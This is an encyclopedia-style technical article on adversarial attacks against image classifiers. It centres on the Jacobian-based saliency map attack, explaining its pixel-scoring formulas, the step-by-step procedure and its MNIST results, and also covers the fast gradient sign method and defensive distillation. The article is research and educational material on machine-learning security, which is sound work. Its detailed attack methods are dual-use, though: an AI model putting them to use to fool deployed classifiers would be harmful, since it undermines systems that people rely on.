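# Saliency-map adversarial attacks on image classifiers and the effect of input preprocessing

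## Classifiers, gradients and adversarial examples before 2015

A saliency-map adversarial attack makes an image classifier mislabel an image by changing a small number of pixels. The attacker uses the classifier's derivatives to compute a score for each pixel, which estimates how far changing that pixel would push the output towards a wrong label. The attacker then changes the top-ranked pixels, usually a few at a time, until the label flips. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which gave the family its name. Defenders have responded by preprocessing the image (filtering it, compressing it or reducing it to its edges) and by training classifiers to have different derivatives. Researchers have disputed since then whether such defences remove the weakness or only hide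 it from attackers who follow derivatives.

### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier is a function. Its input is a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel (red, green, blue) for a colour one, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Its output is one number per class. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write Z(x) for the raw class scores, or logits, and F(x) for the probabilities that the softmax function makes of them:

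F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

Softmax makes every value positive and the total equal to 1. The class with the largest value becomes the label.

Consider a toy classifier with four grey pixels as input and two classes, A and B:

Z_A = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ + x₄

Z_B = −x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ + 0.5x₄

The image (0.8, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4) has logits of 2.05 for A and 0.5 for B. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.82 and 0.18, so the label is A. The derivative of Z_B with respect to the second pixel is 3, so brightening this pixel by 0.1 raises B's logit by 0.3. The same change lowers A's logit by 0.1, because the derivative of Z_A with respect to this pixel is −1. The eight derivatives (two classes, four pixels) form the Jacobian of the logits.

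These derivatives are constant in the toy example, but in a deep network, which has many layers with non-linear functions between them, each derivative holds only near the image where it is computed. Backpropagation, which also supplies the gradients for training, computes the derivatives of one class score with respect to every pixel in a single backward pass. The full Jacobian, which contains these derivatives for every class, takes roughly one pass per class.

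Differentiating the probabilities can give a very different result from differentiating the logits. In the toy example, the derivative of B's probability with respect to the second pixel is 4 times the product of the two probabilities, or about 0.58. If A's logit were 20 above B's, this derivative would be less than 10⁻⁸, but the derivatives of the logits would be unchanged.

Image size determines how many pixels an attacker has to rank. Most experiments use one of three datasets. MNIST holds 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, 10,000 of them for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). The usual ImageNet collection has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Networks take these photographs at various input sizes, and the table uses the input size of Inception v3, a common choice.

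| Dataset | Image size | Input values | Pairs of input values |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28 | 784 | about 307,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 | about 4.7 million |
| ImageNet | 299 × 299 × 3 | 268,203 | about 36 billion |

The last column is included because JSMA scores pixels in pairs. Carlini and Wagner estimate the work of searching all pairs on ImageNet at 2³⁶ per attack step.

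### Saliency maps as pictures

Researchers first ranked pixels by derivative to interpret networks, not to attack them. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) asked which pixels of a given image most influence the score of a given class. For a linear classifier, these are the pixels with the largest weights. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels at that image.

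To compute a saliency map for a class, Simonyan and colleagues ran one backward pass from the class's logit to get its derivative with respect to every input value. They took the absolute values and, for a colour image, kept the largest of each pixel's three, so the map has the same height and width as the image. In the toy example, the map for class A is (2, 1, 0.5, 1) and the map for class B is (1, 3, 1, 0.5). They used logits because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. They credited a 2010 paper with a similar technique for Bayesian classifiers.

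"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" tested whether the bright parts of its saliency maps lie on the object by using the maps in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, where a program must draw a box around each object. The top 5% of pixels in each map supplied a colour model of the foreground and the lowest 30% a colour model of the background. A standard segmentation method then filled in the rest. The network had learned from image labels alone. Its error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on boxes, and 50.0% for the group's own box-trained entry of the year before. This suggests that large derivatives do tend to fall on the object, but the segmentation step tolerates considerable noise in the map, and the challenge did not test how changing the top-ranked pixel affects the label.

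Simonyan and colleagues also interpreted large derivatives in the map as marking the pixels that "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most". An attacker would want to change these pixels, but the map leaves out information needed to do so effectively. It omits the signs of the derivatives, so it does not show whether to brighten or darken a pixel. It also covers only one class at a time, while a change of label depends on at least two.

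### Adversarial examples and the fast gradient sign method

In the same month, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make networks misclassify almost any image by changing it too slightly for people to notice. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Work on evading spam filters had begun about a decade earlier. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the change r with the smallest Euclidean length such that the classifier labels x + r as l and every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1. Exact solutions are hard to compute for a neural network, so they used a general-purpose optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss, the training penalty for failing to output l. They also searched for a suitable weight.

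The method made AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet network, classify a random selection of photographs as "ostrich" with an average distortion of 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale. On MNIST, adversarial distortions of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%, while random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable but left 51% of them correctly classified.

The adversarial examples also fooled networks other than the ones they were built for. Examples built for one small MNIST network fooled a second network of a different size 20.3% of the time, while larger random noise caused the second network no errors. Across all pairs of models, the rate ranged from 2% to 87%, so transfer was common but unreliable at these minimal distortions.

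Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here L is the loss for the correct label y, ∇ₓL is its derivative with respect to each pixel, and ε is a small constant. The attack moves every pixel up or down by exactly ε, whichever increases the loss. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a strong network of the time misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. With ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 images with rescaled pixels, the error rate was 87.15%. On ImageNet, a step of 0.007, the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record, changed the predicted label of one image from panda to gibbon. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent the standard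 strong attack. This method repeats the step many times at a smaller size and, after each step, moves the image back inside the permitted distance from the original.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such a crude step works because networks behave almost linearly, and small changes add up in a linear function. If the weights have average size m and the image has n input values, the step shifts the score by ε·m·n. With ε and m both at 0.1, the shift is about 8 on MNIST and about 2,700 on an ImageNet image, though no single value has moved by more than 0.1. Random noise has no such effect because its contributions cancel on average. The same argument explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a direction that harms one tends to harm another. Linearity is probably not the full explanation. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues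 reviewed half a dozen proposals in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) and still called the cause an open question, and theorists were still studying the phenomenon in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

### How much change counts as small

Apply the fast gradient sign method to the toy image with ε = 0.2. The first and fourth pixels get darker, the second and third brighter, and the image becomes (0.6, 0.4, 0.7, 0.2). The logits are now 1.35 for A and 1.4 for B, so the label is B. The perturbation is (−0.2, +0.2, +0.2, −0.2), and there are three common ways to state its size:

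- L0 counts the entries that changed, here 4.
- L2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares, here 0.4.
- L-infinity is the largest single change, here 0.2.

A budget is an upper limit on one of these numbers. Suppose the attacker instead brightens only the second pixel, from 0.2 to 0.6. The logits become 1.65 and 1.7, and the label is again B. This perturbation has an L0 size of 1 and L2 and L-infinity sizes of 0.4. An L-infinity budget of 0.2 allows only the first attack, an L0 budget of one pixel allows only the second, and any L2 budget allows both or neither.

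The ranking matters in saliency-map attacks because they mostly work under L0 budgets. An L-infinity attacker can use every derivative, however small, and needs only the signs, while a sparse attacker has to forgo thousands of small contributions and find the few pixels with large ones. L0 counts for colour images also differ between papers. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once however many of its three channels change, while each channel counts separately in JSMA, so an L0 figure of 30 can mean ten pixels or thirty.

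None of the three numbers measures how noticeable a change is to people. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call such budgets "highly limited" as models of real threats, but defend them by arguing that a classifier that fails under such a narrow budget will almost certainly fail in more realistic conditions.

### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs one particular wrong label. The difference is large on ImageNet, where an untargeted attack may only swap two similar classes, such as Siberian husky and Alaskan malamute. The choice of target also changes the result of a targeted attack, so Carlini and Wagner report separate figures for the easiest target, a random one and the hardest.

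In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute any derivative. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs or works from a substitute model. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute on the same task, attacks it with full access, and submits the resulting images to the real model. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, did this to commercial classification services with 800 queries each, causing misclassification rates of 96.19% on Amazon's and 88.94% on Google's. Transfer attacks lose more of their effectiveness against a model trained to resist attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy under the strongest white-box attack they tried and 64% under transfer.

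An attacker who knows the model may not know about its defence. An oblivious attacker computes adversarial examples for the undefended classifier, without knowing that a defence is in place. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is fully specified, using that specification. A defence can appear to succeed only because it was tested against oblivious attacks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) retested a published MNIST defence that trains the network to recognise adversarial examples as an extra class. It detected 98.5% of oblivious attacks. When they attacked the defended network directly, they succeeded every time, and the average L2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

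Preprocessing defences have also failed against attackers who know about them. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) attacked two defences that clean up the image before classification. Both had looked strong against attackers who did not know about them, but the new attacks reduced ImageNet accuracy to 0% without changing any input value by more than 4/255.

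*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) treats an adaptive attack that does no better than an oblivious one as a warning sign, because the adaptive attack is probably poor. The defence may also have made the derivatives uninformative while adversarial examples remain close to the input, which is known as gradient masking.

### Success rate and robust accuracy

Attack papers usually report a success rate, the share of attempted images that the classifier gives the wrong label chosen by the attacker. This rate means little without knowing how much the attacker may change each image, since an attacker who can repaint the whole image always succeeds. For JSMA on MNIST, Papernot and colleagues therefore reported both the success rate, 97.10%, and the average share of input values changed, 4.02%.

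Defence papers report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under a given attack and budget. This figure is an upper bound, because a better attack can only lower it. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) therefore introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds.

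By that measure, robustness has improved a great deal since 2017 but remains incomplete. The best CIFAR-10 model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 75.28% robust accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Thirty ImageNet models average 46.69% robust accuracy at 4/255. These L-infinity results do not show how the same models would perform against an attacker who changes twenty pixels by any amount and leaves the rest alone.

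## The Jacobian-based saliency map attack of 2015

JSMA changes few pixels but may change each of them completely, so its budget is measured in L0. Papernot and colleagues released it in November 2015 and presented it at the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2016. It is a targeted white-box attack that needs the network's architecture and weights, but not its training data.

### A network with two inputs

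Papernot and colleagues introduced the idea with a network small enough to plot. It has two inputs between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output. They trained it to compute the logical AND of its inputs, which is 1 if both inputs round to 1 and 0 otherwise, so the correct output for (0.7, 0.3) is 0.

For the input (1, 0.37) the network outputs 0.11, which rounds to the correct answer, 0. Increasing the second value by 0.06, to (1, 0.43), raises the output to 0.95, which rounds to 1. The correct answer is still 0, because the input still rounds to (1, 0), so (1, 0.43) is an adversarial example.

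Between these two points the output rises by 0.84, an average slope of 14. The derivative of the output with respect to the second input has a sharp ridge there and is close to zero over most of the square. An attacker who knows the derivative can tell where a small change will have a large effect. For example, the derivative is small near (1, 0), and adversarial examples are harder to find there than near (1, 0.4). The training data contained only the four corners of the square, so training did not require the output to switch at exactly 0.5.

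### The forward derivative

A classifier with many inputs and outputs has one such derivative for each combination of pixel and class. For an MNIST digit this makes 784 × 10, or 7,840 numbers. Papernot and colleagues call this table, the Jacobian, the forward derivative, because they compute it from the input towards the output. If H_k is the vector of outputs of layer k, W_k its weights, b_k its biases and f_k its activation function, then for pixel i

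∂H_k/∂xᵢ = f_k′(W_k·H_{k−1} + b_k) × (W_k·∂H_{k−1}/∂xᵢ)

A small change in a pixel changes the outputs of one layer, the weights carry this change to the next layer, and the slope of the activation function scales it. Repeating this up to the last layer gives the pixel's effect on every class. The method works for any feedforward network with differentiable activation functions. Backpropagation gives the same values with less computation, because a digit classifier has far fewer classes than input pixels.

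The fast gradient sign method uses the loss gradient, which combines all the classes into one number per pixel. The Jacobian has a separate number for each class, so an attacker can look for a pixel that raises the output for one chosen class and lowers the outputs for the rest.

### The adversarial saliency map

The attack condenses the Jacobian into one score per pixel. For a target class t, let

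aᵢ = ∂Z_t/∂xᵢ

bᵢ = the sum of ∂Z_j/∂xᵢ over all other classes j

So aᵢ is the effect of brightening pixel i on the target class, and bᵢ is the combined effect on all the other classes. An attacker who intends to brighten pixels uses the increasing map:

S⁺(i) = aᵢ · |bᵢ| if aᵢ ≥ 0 and bᵢ ≤ 0, and 0 otherwise

The condition on aᵢ excludes pixels that would lower the target's score when brightened. The condition on bᵢ excludes pixels that would raise the other classes overall, since the target has to overtake them. An attacker who intends to darken pixels needs the opposite signs, because darkening reverses the effect of every derivative:

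S⁻(i) = |aᵢ| · bᵢ if aᵢ ≤ 0 and bᵢ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

Papernot and colleagues used the derivatives of the logits, not of the softmax outputs, because softmax produces extreme derivative values that made the maps less accurate. Logits need not sum to 1, so a pixel can raise the target's logit without lowering the others, and the map has to include a check for both effects.

In the four-pixel toy classifier, where the image has label A and the attacker wants B, the maps are as follows:

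| Pixel | Effect on B (a) | Effect on A (b) | Increasing map | Decreasing map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary saliency map for class B was (1, 3, 1, 0.5), which ranks the first and third pixels equally and does not show whether to brighten or darken each pixel. The adversarial maps show that the attacker should brighten the second pixel or darken the first.

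They also leave out pixels that would help. Brightening the third pixel narrows the gap because B rises twice as fast as A, but the pixel scores zero because A rises too. The fast gradient sign method used both this pixel and the fourth.

The formula has two further weaknesses. Multiplying a and |b| favours pixels that moderately affect both the target and its rivals over pixels that strongly affect only one side. With ten classes, a pixel with a = 5 and b = −0.1 scores 0.5, and a pixel with a = 1 and b = −1 scores 1, although the first raises the target relative to the average rival more than four times as fast. The sum in b also gives every rival equal weight, however unlikely it is to win. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15. The attack will not brighten this pixel, even though the least likely class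 was no obstacle.

### Why the attack picks pixels in pairs

Few single pixels satisfy both sign conditions. Papernot and colleagues therefore score pixels two at a time, so that one can make up for a small flaw in the other. For a pair (p, q), they add the derivatives before applying the conditions:

α = a_p + a_q

β = b_p + b_q

The attack chooses the pair with the largest −α·β among those with α > 0 and β < 0.

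In the paper's example, one pixel has a target derivative of 5 and a sum of 0.1 over the other classes. It fails alone because that sum is slightly positive. Another pixel has a target derivative of −0.5 and a sum of −6. It would strongly lower the other classes, but it fails because it also slightly lowers the target. Together they have α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, so the pair scores 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55.

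Carlini and Wagner considered removing the search over pixel pairs to make the attack computationally feasible on ImageNet, but reported that its success "falls off dramatically" without it. Larger groups would relax the conditions further, but the number of combinations grows quickly. An MNIST image has about 307,000 pairs of pixels and 80 million triples.

Choosing pixels in pairs can also make the attack change more pixels than necessary. In the toy classifier, only the second and third pixels form a qualifying pair, with α = 4, β = −0.5 and a score of 2. The attack would brighten both, although brightening the second alone is enough to change the label.

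### The full procedure

The attacker sets the target class t, the change θ to make to each chosen pixel, and a cap Υ on the percentage of pixels that may change. All pixels start in the search domain, the set from which the attack may choose. It then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
2. Score every pair of pixels in the search domain and take the best.
3. Add θ to both pixels, keeping them between 0 and 1.
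4. Remove from the search domain any changed pixel that has reached 0 or 1.
5. Classify the new image. Stop if the label is t, if the search domain is empty or if the number of steps has reached its limit.

Each step changes two pixels, so on MNIST the limit is 784·Υ/200 steps, rounded down. The main experiments used Υ = 14.5%, which allows 56 steps, or 112 pixels (14.29% of the image).

Papernot and colleagues also used θ = +1, which turns each chosen pixel fully white in one step. They chose this value because smaller or negative ones increased the number of pixels changed. It also shortens the search, since each saturated pixel leaves the search domain immediately.

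A derivative describes only very small changes, so it may not predict the effect of turning a black pixel white. Recomputing the Jacobian after each pair of pixels is changed corrects some of the error. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit rose almost linearly along the straight line from an image to an adversarial example found by their own attack, with a correlation above 0.9 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. If this also holds along JSMA's path, it would help explain why large steps work, because the derivatives at the start would still predict the effect of larger changes fairly well.

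### Results on MNIST

The network under attack was a version of LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading digits. It had two convolutional layers, a hidden layer of 500 neurons and ten outputs, and classified 99.41% of the test digits correctly.

Papernot and colleagues began with ten digits, one from each class, and tried to get each misclassified as each of the nine others, with no limit on the number of pixels changed. All 90 attempts succeeded, whether the attack brightened or darkened pixels. Brightening changed between 2 and 108 pixels, or 0.26% to 13.78% of the image.

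They then took 10,000 digits from each of the training, validation and test sets and tried to get each digit misclassified as each of the nine wrong classes, for a total of 270,000 attempts. With the 14.5% cap and θ = +1, the attack succeeded in 97.10% of them. Successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 of 784. Results were nearly identical across the three sets, so the attack did not depend on whether the digit was in the training set. Each adversarial example took less than a second to make.

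The cap affects both figures. The researchers set it after seeing that a higher one hardly improved the success rate. The average of 32 pixels excludes attempts that reached the cap and failed. With these included, the average distortion is 4.44%.

Other researchers' runs of the brightening attack show how far the pixel count depends on the network and the choice of target:

| Source | Target class | Success rate | Average pixels changed |
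|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | All nine in turn | 97.10% | 32 |
| Wiyatno and colleagues | Easiest | 100% | 34.8 |
| Carlini and Wagner | Easiest | 100% | 20 |
| Carlini and Wagner | Random | 100% | 56 |
| Carlini and Wagner | Hardest | 98% | 180 |

Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful however many pixels it changed. Their attacks changed an average of 180 pixels for the hardest target, well above the original cap of 112, so many would have counted as failures in the 2015 experiment. The high success rate remains valid, but the figure of 32 pixels is specific to one network and one cap.

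Darkening worked less well: with the decreasing map, 64.7% of 9,000 attempts succeeded, and the successful attacks changed 3.62% of the pixels. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing bright pixels removes information the network needs to recognise any digit, including the target. A simpler reason may also be that most of an MNIST image is already black, so a darkening attack can change only the strokes. Wiyatno and colleagues later reported 100% success when darkening, with an average of 32.1 pixels changed, but they kept only the easiest target for each image, so their result does not contradict the 64.7% figure.

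Papernot and colleagues also ran the attack on a completely black image, once for each class. The network classified all the results as digits, and people could recognise the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5. The researchers took this as evidence that the map finds pixels relevant to the class. Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with a stronger attack on their own network and could recognise none of the digits. A network can evidently assign a label to an image that doesn't resemble the digit, so the recognisable shapes may result as much from JSMA adding many white pixels as from what the network needs to assign the label.

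To test one defence, the researchers added 18,000 adversarial examples to the training data, trained a new network and attacked it 9,000 times. Most attacks still succeeded, but the success rate fell by 7.2% and the average distortion rose by 37.5%, which means the attacker had to change more pixels.

### Hardness and adversarial distance

The success rate depended on both the original digit and the target. Images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to change, and images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy. As targets, 1 and 7 were very hard to reach, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy. This fits an attack that can only add white pixels, since a 1 or a 7 has few strokes and the attack cannot erase the rest of the original digit. Papernot and colleagues also tracked the class probabilities during the attacks. The number of pixels needed to leave the original class differed widely between pairs of classes, but the number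 then needed to reach the target was similar. They link the variation to the network being more confident in some original classes than in others.

To compare pairs of classes, they defined the hardness of turning source class s into target class t:

H(s, t) = ∫ ε(s, t, τ) dτ

Here τ is the success rate and ε is the average share of pixels changed at that success rate. Hardness is the area under the curve of ε plotted against τ. To estimate it, they ran the attack with nine caps on the share of pixels changed, between 0.3% and 38.3%, made 9,000 adversarial examples for each cap, and added up the areas between neighbouring points. For example, if one cap gives a success rate of 0.5 with 2% of pixels changed, and the next gives 0.9 with 4%, the area between them adds 0.4 × 3%, or 1.2%, to the hardness.

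Hardness uses more information than the success rate at a single cap, but the area covers only success rates that the attack reaches. A pair of classes for which the attack almost never worked would have a small area and seem easy to attack. This is unlikely to matter much on MNIST, where the largest cap allows 300 changed pixels.

Computing hardness requires thousands of attacks, and it describes classes instead of individual images. A defender would want to know in advance which images are vulnerable. Papernot and colleagues tried several complex estimators before settling on a simple one, the adversarial distance:

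A(X, t) = 1 − (number of non-zero entries in the map for image X and target t) / M

M is the number of pixels. The map comes from the first step of the attack, so the distance can be estimated without running the attack. If many pixels satisfy the sign conditions, the distance is close to 0 and the image should be easy to push into class t. If almost none do, the distance is close to 1. In the experiments, they counted pairs of pixels instead of single pixels because the attack selects pixels in pairs. They also defined the robustness of a whole network as the smallest adversarial distance over all images and targets.

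They computed the distance for 1,000 digits and averaged it for each pair of classes. The resulting chart resembled the hardness chart, which supports using the distance to estimate average hardness for pairs of classes on that one network. It is weaker evidence that the distance can identify a vulnerable image, which is what they defined it to do.

Adversarial distance is higher when the saliency map has fewer non-zero entries, regardless of their size, so it can overstate robustness. In the toy classifier, the increasing map for class B has one non-zero entry out of four, which gives a distance of 0.75. Counting pairs instead gives one out of six, or a distance of 0.83. Brightening the pixel with the non-zero entry by 0.4 changes the label, even though both distances imply that the image is fairly safe.

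The problem is more serious when adversarial distance is used to evaluate defences. A defence that reduced all derivatives to zero would empty the saliency map and give the network a perfect robustness of 1, even if all its adversarial examples remained. Adversarial distance therefore cannot distinguish a network that is no longer vulnerable from one with gradient masking.

### What people see

Papernot and colleagues tested whether people could still read the attacked digits. They asked 349 participants on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, whether each image showed a digit and, if so, which one.

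| Images shown | Recognised as a digit | Correct digit named |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| Up to 14.29% of pixels changed | 95% | 90% |
| More than 14.29% changed | – | 71% |

The 14.29% threshold equals 112 pixels, the most that an attack could change in the main experiments. Nearly all the successful attacks therefore fall in the range where people still read most digits correctly, though they no longer read correctly about one in twenty of the digits they otherwise would have. The result for the whole range is also weak evidence about images close to the threshold, since the average successful attack changed less than a third as many pixels.

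The researchers also varied θ. When pixels changed by up to 0.7 in either direction, participants read the digits about as well as the originals. With a full change of +1 or −1, their accuracy fell to about 90%. A smaller θ therefore keeps the digits more legible, but the attacker has to change more pixels.

The study supports the claim that people can still read JSMA's digits, but it does not establish that every change of fewer than 112 pixels is harmless. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tried to change which digit people see while altering as few pixels as possible. They compared each digit with the closest training image of a different class and copied over groups of pixels that differed. For 55 of 100 digits, at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new label. These successful changes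 averaged 25.9 pixels, compared with 32 for JSMA. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5.

The position of the changed pixels explains the difference. JSMA tends to scatter white specks that people can ignore, while Tramèr and colleagues redrew the strokes. A classifier that gave the same label after every 32-pixel change would therefore mislabel some digits.

JSMA's changes can be visible even when the digit remains legible. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks*, compared images from four attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and judged JSMA's changes the easiest to see. They point out that people notice changes more readily in uniform areas than in busy ones. The background of an MNIST digit is uniformly black, and JSMA puts fully white pixels into it. Papernot and colleagues found the version that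 darkens pixels harder to spot than the one that brightens them, but it also failed more often.

### Differences between neighbouring pixels

The specks also increase the differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels. Papernot and colleagues squared these differences and added them up for each image. The total was always higher for attacked digits than for unaltered ones.

A single white pixel on a black background differs by 1 from each of its four direct neighbours, so it adds 4 to the sum, and 32 isolated white pixels add 128. Smooth strokes add much less per pixel because most pixels inside them have neighbours of similar brightness.

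The researchers suggested this as a way to detect adversarial examples, but warned that there was no reason to assume it would work reliably in other settings. Photographs contain fine texture that raises the sum without any attack. An attacker who knows about the test can also lower the sum. Because the differences are squared, two isolated pixels at half brightness add 2, while one at full brightness adds 4. Choosing pixels next to existing strokes would lower the sum further. The observation still anticipated defences that filter out isolated extreme pixels, such as the one Zuo, Yang and colleagues built in *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples* (2018).

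### Greedy search and its cost

JSMA selects the best pair of pixels at each step and never reverses the choice, which Papernot and colleagues describe as a search "without backtracking". With θ = +1, a chosen pixel stays white until the end, even if later changes have made it unnecessary. The best pair at the start may also not belong to the smallest set of pixels that would change the label.

Carlini and Wagner measured the effect of this by building an L0 attack that works in the opposite direction. JSMA starts with no changed pixels and adds to them. Their attack first allows every pixel to change, finds an adversarial example with a small L2 distance, and restores the pixel that contributes least. It repeats this until it can't find an adversarial example with the pixels that remain. For random targets on MNIST, it changed 16 pixels on average, compared with 56 for JSMA on the same network.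 Part of this reduction may come from allowing intermediate brightness values. The attack was two to ten times slower than their optimised version of JSMA.

JSMA's own computation goes mainly into the pair search. A pair's score is the product of two sums, so the best pair may consist of two pixels that each score zero alone, as in the example with 26.55. Sorting the pixels by their individual scores would miss such a pair, so the attack has to examine every pair. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of pixels, so doubling an image's width and height gives four times as many pixels and about sixteen times as many pairs. Norton and Qi (2017), in *Adversarial-Playground*, call the search "prohibitively expensive" for large inputs and present a variant that shortens it. Among other later variants, Wiyatno and Xu's *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) drops the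 fixed target, and *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (2020) weights the scores by class probability.

JSMA required so much computation on ImageNet that Carlini and Wagner could not run it and recorded it as failing on every image. The network was still vulnerable to sparse changes. Their own L0 attack succeeded on every image they tried, changing an average of 410 of the 89,401 pixels for a random target.

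## Defensive distillation and its defeat, 2015 to 2017

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, who invented JSMA, soon proposed a defence against it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). The defence changed how the network learns and needed no adversarial examples. It reduced JSMA's success rate on MNIST from 95.89% to 0.45%, and accuracy hardly changed. In 2016 Carlini and Wagner showed that adversarial examples still existed for distilled networks, nearly as close to the original images as before.

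### Training at a high temperature

Distillation began as a way to shrink networks. A large network labels the training images with its output probabilities, and a smaller network learns from those labels. Defensive distillation uses the same architecture for both networks because its purpose is to resist attacks, not to save computation.

Both networks use a softmax with an extra constant, the temperature T:

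F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ/T)

The ordinary softmax has T = 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal, and a lower one pushes the largest towards 1. The order of the classes stays the same, so the temperature has no effect on the label. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 20 or 100.
2. Run the teacher on every training image at the same temperature and keep its probabilities as soft labels.
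3. Train a second network, the distilled network, on the soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Set the temperature to 1 when the distilled network classifies new images.

A badly written 7 might have a soft label of 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1. Its ordinary label is 1 for 7 and 0 for every other digit.

### The argument for smoother models

JSMA and the fast gradient sign method both rely on large derivatives. Papernot and colleagues therefore wanted a smoother classifier, whose output stays nearly constant around each image, so that an attacker would have to make larger changes. They defined a network's robustness as the average size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

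They expected soft labels to help because ordinary labels push a network towards certainty, even for an 8 that looks partly like a 3. Soft labels tie each output to the likelihood of its class, which should keep the network from fitting individual images too closely. They supported this with a theorem that a stable learning rule will generalise to new data if it also minimises training error, but conceded they had not proved that distilled networks generalise better. They also noted that perfect training would make the second network's outputs identical to the teacher's. Any benefit from the soft labels would therefore have to come from imperfections in training.

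The second part of the argument concerns the temperature. Differentiating the softmax gives

∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/T) · Fᵢ · Σₗ Fₗ · (∂Zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂Zₗ/∂xⱼ)

Papernot and colleagues concluded that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature T reduces every derivative, because T divides both the whole expression and the logits inside the exponentials. At test time T returns to 1, which removes this reduction. They expected the lower sensitivity to persist in the weights, which do not change with the temperature, but called for further formal analysis.

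They did not expect an arms race with attackers. They thought the existing attacks were close to optimal for any model, and that it was unclear how an attacker could use knowledge of the defence.

### The first results

Papernot and colleagues trained nine-layer networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They took 100 test images from each dataset and used JSMA to try to make the network classify each image as each of the nine wrong classes, changing at most 112 input values.

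| Training temperature | JSMA success, MNIST | JSMA success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Distillation changed accuracy by less than 1.4 percentage points on either dataset, and sometimes improved it on CIFAR-10. At T = 1 the network still learns from soft labels, yet JSMA succeeded about as often as without the defence. This suggests the protection came mainly from the difference between the training and test temperatures. Consistent with this, when they trained a network at the usual temperature on labels of about 0.9 for the correct class and small values for the rest, 86% of attacks succeeded. They attributed the weak protection to the labels' lack of information about which classes resemble each other, but the temperature also stayed the same between training and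 testing.

Distillation reduced the derivatives as intended. The number of CIFAR-10 test images with an average derivative smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ rose from 8 of 10,000 without distillation to 7,908 at a distillation temperature of T = 100. Papernot and colleagues described reductions by a factor of up to 10³⁰ and interpreted them as evidence of a smoother model.

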